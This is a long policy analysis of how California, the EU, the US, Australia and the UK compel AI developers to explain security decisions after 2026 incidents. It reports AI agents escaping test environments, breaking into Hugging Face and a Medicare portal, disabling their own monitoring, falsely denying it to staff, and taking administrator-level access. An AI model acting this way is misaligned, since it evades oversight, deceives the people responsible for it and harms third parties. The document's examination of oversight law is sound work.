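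These agents were doing ordinary internal work, so the exception for evaluations would not help OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue that the false denial came after the monitoring was disabled and so was not a means of disabling it, but a lie that stops staff from switching the monitoring back on also subverts it. It is harder to say whether the case demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In practice, the developer makes that judgement first. If it decides the risk did not increase, it has no report to file, and the Office of Emergency Services may never learn that the developer made a decision it could review.

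### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

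Australia's reporting rules applied to the organisation that was breached. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it has a significant impact. Both rules depend on the victim noticing the intrusion. Neither required OpenAI, which ran the intruding agent, to tell Australian officials what the agent had done.

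Like the Hugging Face attack, a breach with minor effects and no injuries falls outside three of SB 53's definitions of a reportable incident, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agent had deceived the company in the way the law specifies. Even then, the report would have gone to California, and the legislature's list of bodies that may receive copies does not include foreign governments.

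A better rule would require a developer whose model enters a system without permission to notify the system's owner and a public authority in the owner's country. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not guarantee early warning, because the developer must first find the breach, but it would at least prevent the developer from waiting once it knows. Australia has since begun planning its own law.

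### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Several states responded to the Hugging Face attack with existing powers. Alabama began to investigate whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a group of attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could demonstrate that such testing was safe. This demand for proof is far more ambitious than anything in SB 53's reporting rules, but the letter does not legally oblige OpenAI to stop testing. Its main legal effect is to make destroying evidence very risky for OpenAI, because the company could no longer claim that it had not expected a lawsuit.

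Bonta had more leverage in California because he could issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them. His September subpoena to OpenAI did not depend on whether the Hugging Face attack was a critical safety incident. He could also ask about a class of events, including ones that had harmed nobody. A developer filing under SB 53 describes a single event that it has already decided is reportable.

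According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. That is roughly a third, though the two numbers may not be fully comparable, because one published incident can involve several losses of control, and some of the unpublished ones may have ended before an agent reached anyone else's system. OpenAI may also have been working through a backlog, since the number of published cases had risen from 19 to 27 in a month. But officials could see none of this until they investigated, and a state agency could have handled even 80 reports.

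Bonta had much less success getting the details. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". An investigator needs to know, for each incident, what the agent did, which safeguard failed, when staff noticed and what they changed. With only the total, Bonta could show that OpenAI had a recurring problem but not how serious it was. He filed the November lawsuit, and may also have asked a court to enforce the subpoena.

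He relies on two broad state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he argues that OpenAI misled the public when it promised robust monitoring and secure test environments. The Attorney General only has to show that those promises were likely to deceive people, not that a particular customer relied on them. His best evidence may be OpenAI's own account of the attack. OpenAI had promised constant oversight, but it says it learned that it had lost control when Hugging Face told it days later.

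The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with a right shared by a community or a large number of people. In the press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This claim looks harder to prove. The known victims are particular organisations, and OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company is a private wrong for which that company can sue. Bonta answers that the same testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. A court that accepted this would treat the risk itself as the public harm, which would make the claim useful against developers whose tests have not yet injured anyone.

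He could not easily have sued over a failure to report, because a California official had already said publicly that no report was due. The laws he chose also allow different remedies. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that he wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people lost because of them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53, though California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a business misled. The court order probably matters more to the state than the money, since a judge could require changes to how OpenAI tests its models and monitor whether it makes them.

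OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. It also promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office.

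OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar failures, and it has published more about its own than any American law clearly required. But this is a weak answer to a claim of deception, because a company can mislead people about a problem that its competitors also have. In the statement quoted by the Associated Press and Smalley, OpenAI does not dispute the figure of more than 80 or explain why it had published only some of the incidents.

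The lawsuit could also discourage openness. Much of what Bonta alleges comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its October admission that agents had disabled monitoring, so other developers might decide it is safer to publish less. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because developers could not avoid trouble by staying silent. But the current duty covers so few incidents that developers still give prosecutors more to use when they voluntarily disclose more.

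The state makes the allegations "on information and belief", the usual phrase for claims that a plaintiff thinks are true but cannot yet prove. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath about each incident. OpenAI could object that a request is too broad or would expose trade secrets, and a judge would then decide how much it has to hand over.

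## The European Union's power to demand documents and test models

California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to describe every incident it knew about. In October 2026, the European Commission asked the company for much the same information, under a law that allows fines for an incomplete answer.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, which it calls providers, wherever they are based. The Commission can question a provider, test its model, require changes, take the model off the market and impose fines. Its AI Office does most of this work. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", whose abilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

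### What providers must do before anyone asks

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and must give this to the AI Office on request. The provider doesn't have to publish the documentation, so it has less reason to leave out details that would help an attacker than a developer publishing a transparency report in California.

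The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a reprint of the provision, lists four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure.

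The European requirement that security be "adequate" is a different kind of duty from those in California's SB 53. A developer that honestly described weak security and applied it as described could comply with SB 53 and still break EU law. The Commission can therefore ask whether a security decision was good enough, and a provider cannot answer just by describing its security.

### What the Code of Practice adds

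The Act does not specify how much protection is adequate. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides such details. Signatories can rely on it until the EU has a formal technical standard. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55.

Under that chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. The signatory must describe the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must update the report if it later has good grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification.

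No American law covered so far requires a developer to justify a particular release in this way. If Anthropic followed the Code when it launched Fable 5 in Europe, the AI Office already had a written justification for the release on the day American officials were arguing with the company by telephone. The Code's main weakness is that signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A provider with lax criteria can coherently justify a dangerous release, and the AI Office then has to challenge the criteria themselves.

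To protect model weights, the Code requires a signatory to name the attackers it intends to keep out, including outside criminals and insiders, and to choose measures that would stop them. The expected measures include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption, strict limits on which people and programs can read the weights, background checks and independent security reviews. The Code also treats the model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights out of the company. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must be able to show that it does.

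Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The list included no Chinese developers.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as one that does, but it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about them. Meta, which has not signed, may therefore have to explain more than its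 competitors, and without an agreed template.

### From a question to a fine

*Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for every failure, from withholding a document to leaving a dangerous model on sale. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The European Commission can fine providers for negligent as well as deliberate failures.

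| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it must state | What the provider must do | What it can be fined for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance, or its scientific panel needs it and makes a substantiated request | Legal basis, purpose, information required, deadline and possible fines | Supply its documentation and any other information requested | No answer, or an incorrect, incomplete or misleading one |
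| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers under Article 91 were insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline, possible fines and the technical form of access | Give access to the model | Failing to give access |
| Measures (Article 93) | They are necessary and appropriate; for risk mitigation, an evaluation must first have raised serious and substantiated concern | The exact grounds | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Failing to comply |
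| Fine (Article 101) | The provider has intentionally or negligently broken the Act or failed at an earlier step | Its preliminary findings | Nothing, but it may reply with evidence | The breach itself |

An information request from the European Commission must help to assess compliance. The Commission could therefore ask why a developer thought a sandbox was secure enough, but it would struggle to justify asking about the commercial reasons for a launch date. A developer may also resist questions that would force it to admit an infringement, because EU law recognises a limited privilege against self-incrimination.

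Two sources help the Commission decide what to ask, and California's Office of Emergency Services lacks them or has them only in part. The first is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to risks. The second, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), is a secure channel through which people who work with a provider can report violations directly to the AI Office.

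If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model for itself, after consulting a board of the member states. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's official text, mentions access through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), specify what this includes. Officials may ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they tested.

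With this access, the AI Office could check claims that the public has to take on trust. For example, the success rate that Anthropic reported for its new classifier in June depends on which cases Anthropic tested. Evaluators with the model and its safeguards could test other cases, then turn the classifier off to see what it had been blocking. But any extra copy of the weights could be stolen, so it would be safer for evaluators to work on the provider's servers whenever they can. The rules partly address this risk by requiring the Commission to assess the security arrangements of any outside expert before appointing them.

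In the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the first power is to request measures for complying with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation and with the EU representatives of foreign providers. This power does not cover Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity requirement. Read literally, the Commission therefore cannot use it to tell a provider to bring its cybersecurity up to the required standard. It would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious systemic risk, or take the heavier step of restricting or withdrawing the model. The Commission can still fine a provider for breaking Article 55, so what it lacks is mainly a milder remedy.

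A provider can also offer commitments during a "structured dialogue", the Act's term for talks with the AI Office before a measure is requested. The Commission may then make those commitments binding, and it can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June were not binding in this way.

### What the Commission owes the provider

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. An authority that decides against a company must state the exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge the decision. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before the decision takes effect. In an emergency, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its action. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces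 a recital that describes these rights as a safeguard for cases that the Act's own procedures do not cover.

The Commission can act almost as fast as Lutnick did. Before it opens a formal case, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. But it must first find, at least provisionally, that the provider has broken the Act. Lutnick did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law. To act on the evidence Anthropic says it received on 12 June, the Commission would have needed to argue that one narrow jailbreak showed a failure to mitigate systemic risk.

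Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends its preliminary findings to the provider, which has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The draft rules had allowed as little as 14 days, according to PPC Land. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. A small group of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file. If the Commission imposes a fine, the provider can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review it, and the court may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

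A provider facing a European fine should therefore know the case against it beforehand, unlike Anthropic when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. These steps also make European enforcement slow. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

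The Commission sought access to frontier models before it could require it, as its enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reports that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. Euronews put the delay at three months in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that officials were discussing the summer's hacking incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

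By early September the European Commission had sent its first formal questions about security to several developers, which it did not name. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview about the questions with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Commission asked how the developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they follow the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

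Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that these first requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. Euronews made the inquiry public on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

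The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that panel members contributed questions for the companies. The companies had to tell the Commission about every time a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. These questions are much better than those on California's incident form, because they apply even if nobody was killed or injured, and because a company can hardly say what it changed in a risk assessment without revealing what it had got wrong.

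Answering such questions selectively is also risky. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, misleading the Commission or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". If OpenAI gave the Commission a much shorter list of incidents than it reportedly gave California in response to a similar question, it would have to explain the difference.

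On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that these could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so it had apparently not yet used its power to test a model in either case.

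The Commission can request information and evaluate models without opening formal proceedings. Opening them would mean that it was considering a fine. Staffing may limit how much it can check before then. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. These staff have to cover every frontier developer that sells in Europe, though the Commission can appoint outside experts for evaluations.

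### Whether research and testing are exempt

OpenAI and Anthropic can object that the incidents happened during testing, which the Act largely exempts. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, says that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It adds that Article 3(63) leaves models used for such work out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model. On this reading, Article 55 did not apply to the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face.

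Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said that legislators had never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say an agent's escape meant its developer had put it into service. The exemption also has a sensible purpose. Researchers often need to build a model before anyone can tell how dangerous it is, and legislators did not want product rules to apply to every experiment.

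A Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why Europeans have an interest in the test, but it does not fit the Act's text very well. The Act applies when a company supplies a model to the European market, and breaking into someone's servers is not supplying them with a model. The testing exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape.

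The Commission has a stronger argument if it starts from the models that both companies already sell. Article 55 requires their providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. Recital 114 mentions evaluations before a model first goes on the market and appropriate measures throughout its life. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret EU laws. If the exemption covered everything before a release, the Commission could never check whether a provider had done the required evaluations. The Commission can therefore ask about decisions made before the launch of a model that is now on sale.

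This argument may apply to at least part of the Anthropic case. Mythos 5, one of the models that broke into outside organisations, is the same underlying model as Fable 5. If the test took place after Fable 5 went on sale in Europe, Anthropic would find it hard to invoke the exemption for pre-market testing. If it took place earlier, the Commission could still ask whether Anthropic had learned about the break-in before the launch and, if not, why its evaluations had missed it.

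OpenAI's experimental models are harder to bring under the Act unless OpenAI later released them. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but this does not by itself answer the objection that Article 55 applies only to marketed models. The duty to protect marketed models may offer a better route. California alleges that groups of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems. If those systems held the weights of a model on sale in Europe, or controlled access to them, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had protected that model adequately, regardless of whether the intruder was a criminal or an unreleased model.

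The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model may count as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. This could help the Commission question a developer that uses an unreleased model for everyday work in a European office. It would be less useful against a company that does so only in the United States, and it does not apply to a model that is only being tested.

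The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before 2 August 2026, when its power to impose fines began. The attack on Hugging Face happened before that date, but the duties in Article 55 had applied since August 2025. A court may have to decide the question. Neither company could use this argument to excuse a misleading reply sent in October.

These objections are therefore stronger against a fine for the escapes than against a demand to explain them. To request information, the Commission only has to show that it needs it to assess a provider's compliance. To tell whether the exemption applies, the Commission may need to know when a test took place, which model was involved and what that model reached. OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused to answer and argued the point in court, but both replied.

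## Voluntary undertakings and proposals to make them law

OpenAI and Anthropic answered the European Commission knowing that it could fine them if they did not. Other governments learn about new models mostly because developers have agreed to tell them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent. A company that stopped cooperating with either body would face no statutory penalty.

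### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to turn such arrangements into a regular scheme. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose trusted partners, who get the model early and can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

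Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, so officials could see a model well before the public does. ABC News instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

Developers in this scheme offer officials a model to test, but the order doesn't ask them to describe how they secured it. Testers could find out whether the model can break into a network, but not who can copy its weights or which risks the company considered and accepted. Anthropic went further in June by promising officials early access to its safeguards as well. The scheme's threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might never qualify.

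Officials explain little in return. They share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the benchmark is secret. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the White House went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. A month later the public still had not seen it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups welcomed the administration's efforts but urged Trump to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether developers had agreed to answer questions about their safeguards or only to hand over a model.

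A company that ignores the scheme faces no penalty. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new models. That statement gives developers limited protection, because the order also preserves every department's existing legal powers and gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government. Anthropic could not have relied on that statement when Lutnick restricted Fable 5 under export law ten days later. R Street's complaint that Lutnick had imposed the regime Trump rejected is therefore a stronger political objection than a legal one.

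Some people in Trump's circle opposed even a voluntary review. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before it was due, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. BGR calls the June text a scaled-back version of the draft, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. If Lennett is right, the objections delayed the order by twelve days but changed little in it.

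Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but stresses how much it sets up, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. Congress could later make the review compulsory without having to design it first.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Agencies had not finished the framework when the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol in late June. OpenAI agreed to offer the model temporarily to only a select group of government-approved customers. This resembles the early access for trusted partners in Trump's order, but OpenAI had no finished framework to consult about how long the review would last or what would end it.

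It is hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. Anthropic had lost both of its new models two weeks earlier, after it kept Fable 5 running against officials' wishes, and OpenAI could see the risk without being threatened. Refusing would not have violated the June order, but the Commerce Department could then have sent OpenAI an is-informed letter, which would have raised the same doubts about whether online access to a model is an export.

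A developer may also have to explain less about its safeguards if it limits a release, as the early return of Mythos 5 to approved organisations suggests.

### The White House Accord

Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta signed it despite having refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty. That objection hardly applies to the accord, because no court can enforce it.

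The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic earlier in the year, is one of the vice chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now undertaken to do.

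By 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A developer that keeps these promises will have to explain itself to more people than before, because an auditor and independent directors can ask why a control is good enough. But the company hires the auditor, and the directors sit on its board. None of the five dated commitments requires a company to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

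The deadline for auditors is also weaker than it sounds. Stan points out that auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December, keep the auditor's task narrow and still meet its commitment. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so an auditor may find that a company fully complies with standards it wrote for itself, even if they require very little.

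The Accord carries no penalty for missing a date (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company that broke its promises could still face consequences under other laws. If it announced an audit that it had not commissioned, it might violate California's SB 53, which prohibits misleading the public about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Investigators with subpoena powers, such as California's Attorney General, could also demand an audit report once one exists, even though the Accord gives them no right to it. The administration that negotiated the Accord also controls export licences and federal contracts, both of which it has already used against Anthropic.

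Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the Accord binding regulation. The vice president gave little sign of wanting this. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

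### Australia's plan for a regulator

Australia's government decided to impose binding requirements on AI developers after OpenAI took months to tell it about the Medicare breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November 2026. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would have to maintain security controls during development and deployment, assess risks, submit their models to third-party evaluation, keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, and report incidents promptly.

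They would have to give these explanations to a new AI safety regulator, which would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute on technical questions. The regulator could impose penalties that the government calls "significant". That word could describe California's $1 million or the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover, which companies of this size would treat very differently.

A duty to have security controls would give the regulator grounds to ask developers why they chose theirs, as the EU's duty of adequate cybersecurity does. If the duty covered the development stage, Australia could also avoid the argument that the European Commission now faces over its testing exemption. But OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models mainly in the United States, so Australian legislators would have to say how much of that work their law applies to.

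The proposed duty to report incidents is one of 18 recommendations from a government review of the Medicare breach. It would require AI developers to report unauthorised access or system breaches. If legislators adopt it in that form, developers would have to report unauthorised access even if it caused little damage or hurt nobody. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said the aim was that reporting "occurs immediately" when AI goes rogue.

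### The British proposals

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-known government testing bodies, but no frontier AI law backs it. In *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published on 18 November 2026, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs called the institute's work invaluable. It also warned that a company cooperating by choice can still withhold a new model until launch, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when the institute disputes its view that a model is safe. The last may matter most, because without legal powers the institute can correctly judge a model unsafe and still be unable to stop its release.

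The committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework, and five concern what developers have to disclose. The government has no statutory power to access models and no right to see evidence of safety before release. There is also no independent check on safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting, and too little protection for whistleblowers. If Parliament closed all five gaps, a developer would have to show why it thought a model was safe before releasing it, allow an independent check, and report anything that went wrong afterwards, and its staff could contradict it more safely.

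The committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable, so companies would ultimately explain their security decisions to ministers. The main sanction would be a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants better liability rules, and controls on how companies train, contain and internally use their models.

The first item on its list is the lack of any definition of unacceptable harm. This affects every other proposal, because however much evidence a developer provided, officials would have no agreed way to judge whether it was enough.

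The committee also suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. British workplace safety law shows how such a duty can lead companies to explain their decisions, even without a separate power to demand explanations. An employer prosecuted for failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An AI developer with the same burden would have a strong reason to record its security decisions, and the grounds for them, when it made them. The committee regards the duty as one of five approaches that may have to work together, along with targeted legislation, digital rights, criminal law against misuse and an international convention.

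Two other parliamentary committees had raised similar concerns in September. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, Alex Sobel called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

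Prime Minister Andy Burnham adopted some of this on 30 November, when he gave MPs four principles for AI. People should stay in control of it. Developers should concentrate on putting it in the hands of good actors. They should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Burnham had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

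*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript of an exchange between Burnham and Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham didn't address the redactions, but said some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. If Byrne's description is fair, it points to a common weakness of voluntary evaluation, which is that the company that gives an evaluator access can also limit what the evaluator makes public.

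### Why the UK business secretary rejected a law

Six days after Burnham spoke, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds ruled out legislation to require independent testing of frontier models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he thought unilateral British rules could restrict access to technology developed overseas. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him calling it "counterproductive" to take a legal step and lose the frontier models as a result. He argued that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for", because companies develop those models first in the United States and later in China.

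Burnham's and Reynolds's positions are compatible, at least as stated. Burnham presented his principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and he did not promise a British statute. But Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, notes that Reynolds spoke after a week of warnings from MI6 and from Burnham himself. If the government thinks the danger is close but wants to address it through a treaty, it will have to rely on developers' goodwill for some time.

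Reynolds has a point about bargaining power, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and a developer might delay a British launch if testing cost more than the early sales were worth. The committee had acknowledged that most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. Australia has the same difficulty and a smaller economy, but its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, drew the opposite conclusion, saying that Australia "must engage" if it wants to maximise its agency over the technology.

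Recent events also weaken Reynolds's argument. British users lost Fable 5 in June because of an American order, which regulatory restraint in Britain would not have prevented. Developers already prepare safety documentation for the EU and California, so sending a copy to British officials would add little to their costs. His objection is mainly to testing before release and applies much less to incident reporting, since a company can tell officials about a break-in without postponing a launch.

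The AI Security Institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements, which is consistent with its role as a research body that depends on developers for access. Engineers may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them. A legislature that wants both candour and enforcement might therefore do better to give enforcement powers to a separate regulator, as Australia plans to do.

### Examiners inside the companies

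*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US paper of November 2026, proposes stationing examiners inside AI companies, the most intrusive of the recent proposals. Burnham mentioned the same possibility that month, and Governor Newsom had asked California's agencies in September to consider placing auditors inside companies. Nuclear regulators have long kept resident inspectors at power plants.

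An on-site examiner could obtain explanations that regulators would not get from information requests and incident reports. The examiner can ask an engineer why the team loosened a classifier last week, before anything has gone wrong and before lawyers have prepared an answer. At OpenAI, an examiner with access to the monitoring logs might have learned about the dozens of losses of control that the company had not published.

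This would work only if the examiner had a legal right to see records and worked for an agency that could act on the findings. Otherwise the company could decide which meetings to open and which logs to share. The examiner would also need to understand the technology about as well as the company's staff do, and governments compete with the companies being examined to hire such people. Over time, an examiner may come to see problems the way the company's staff do. Each additional person with access to weights or security plans adds to the risk of a leak, so an examiner would need at least the same vetting as an employee.

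These examiners would differ from the auditors in the White House Accord mainly because they would work for the government, not the company. An examiner who found a serious weakness would report it to an agency rather than to the company, and the agency could then demand that the company justify itself or repair the fault.

### The case against compulsion

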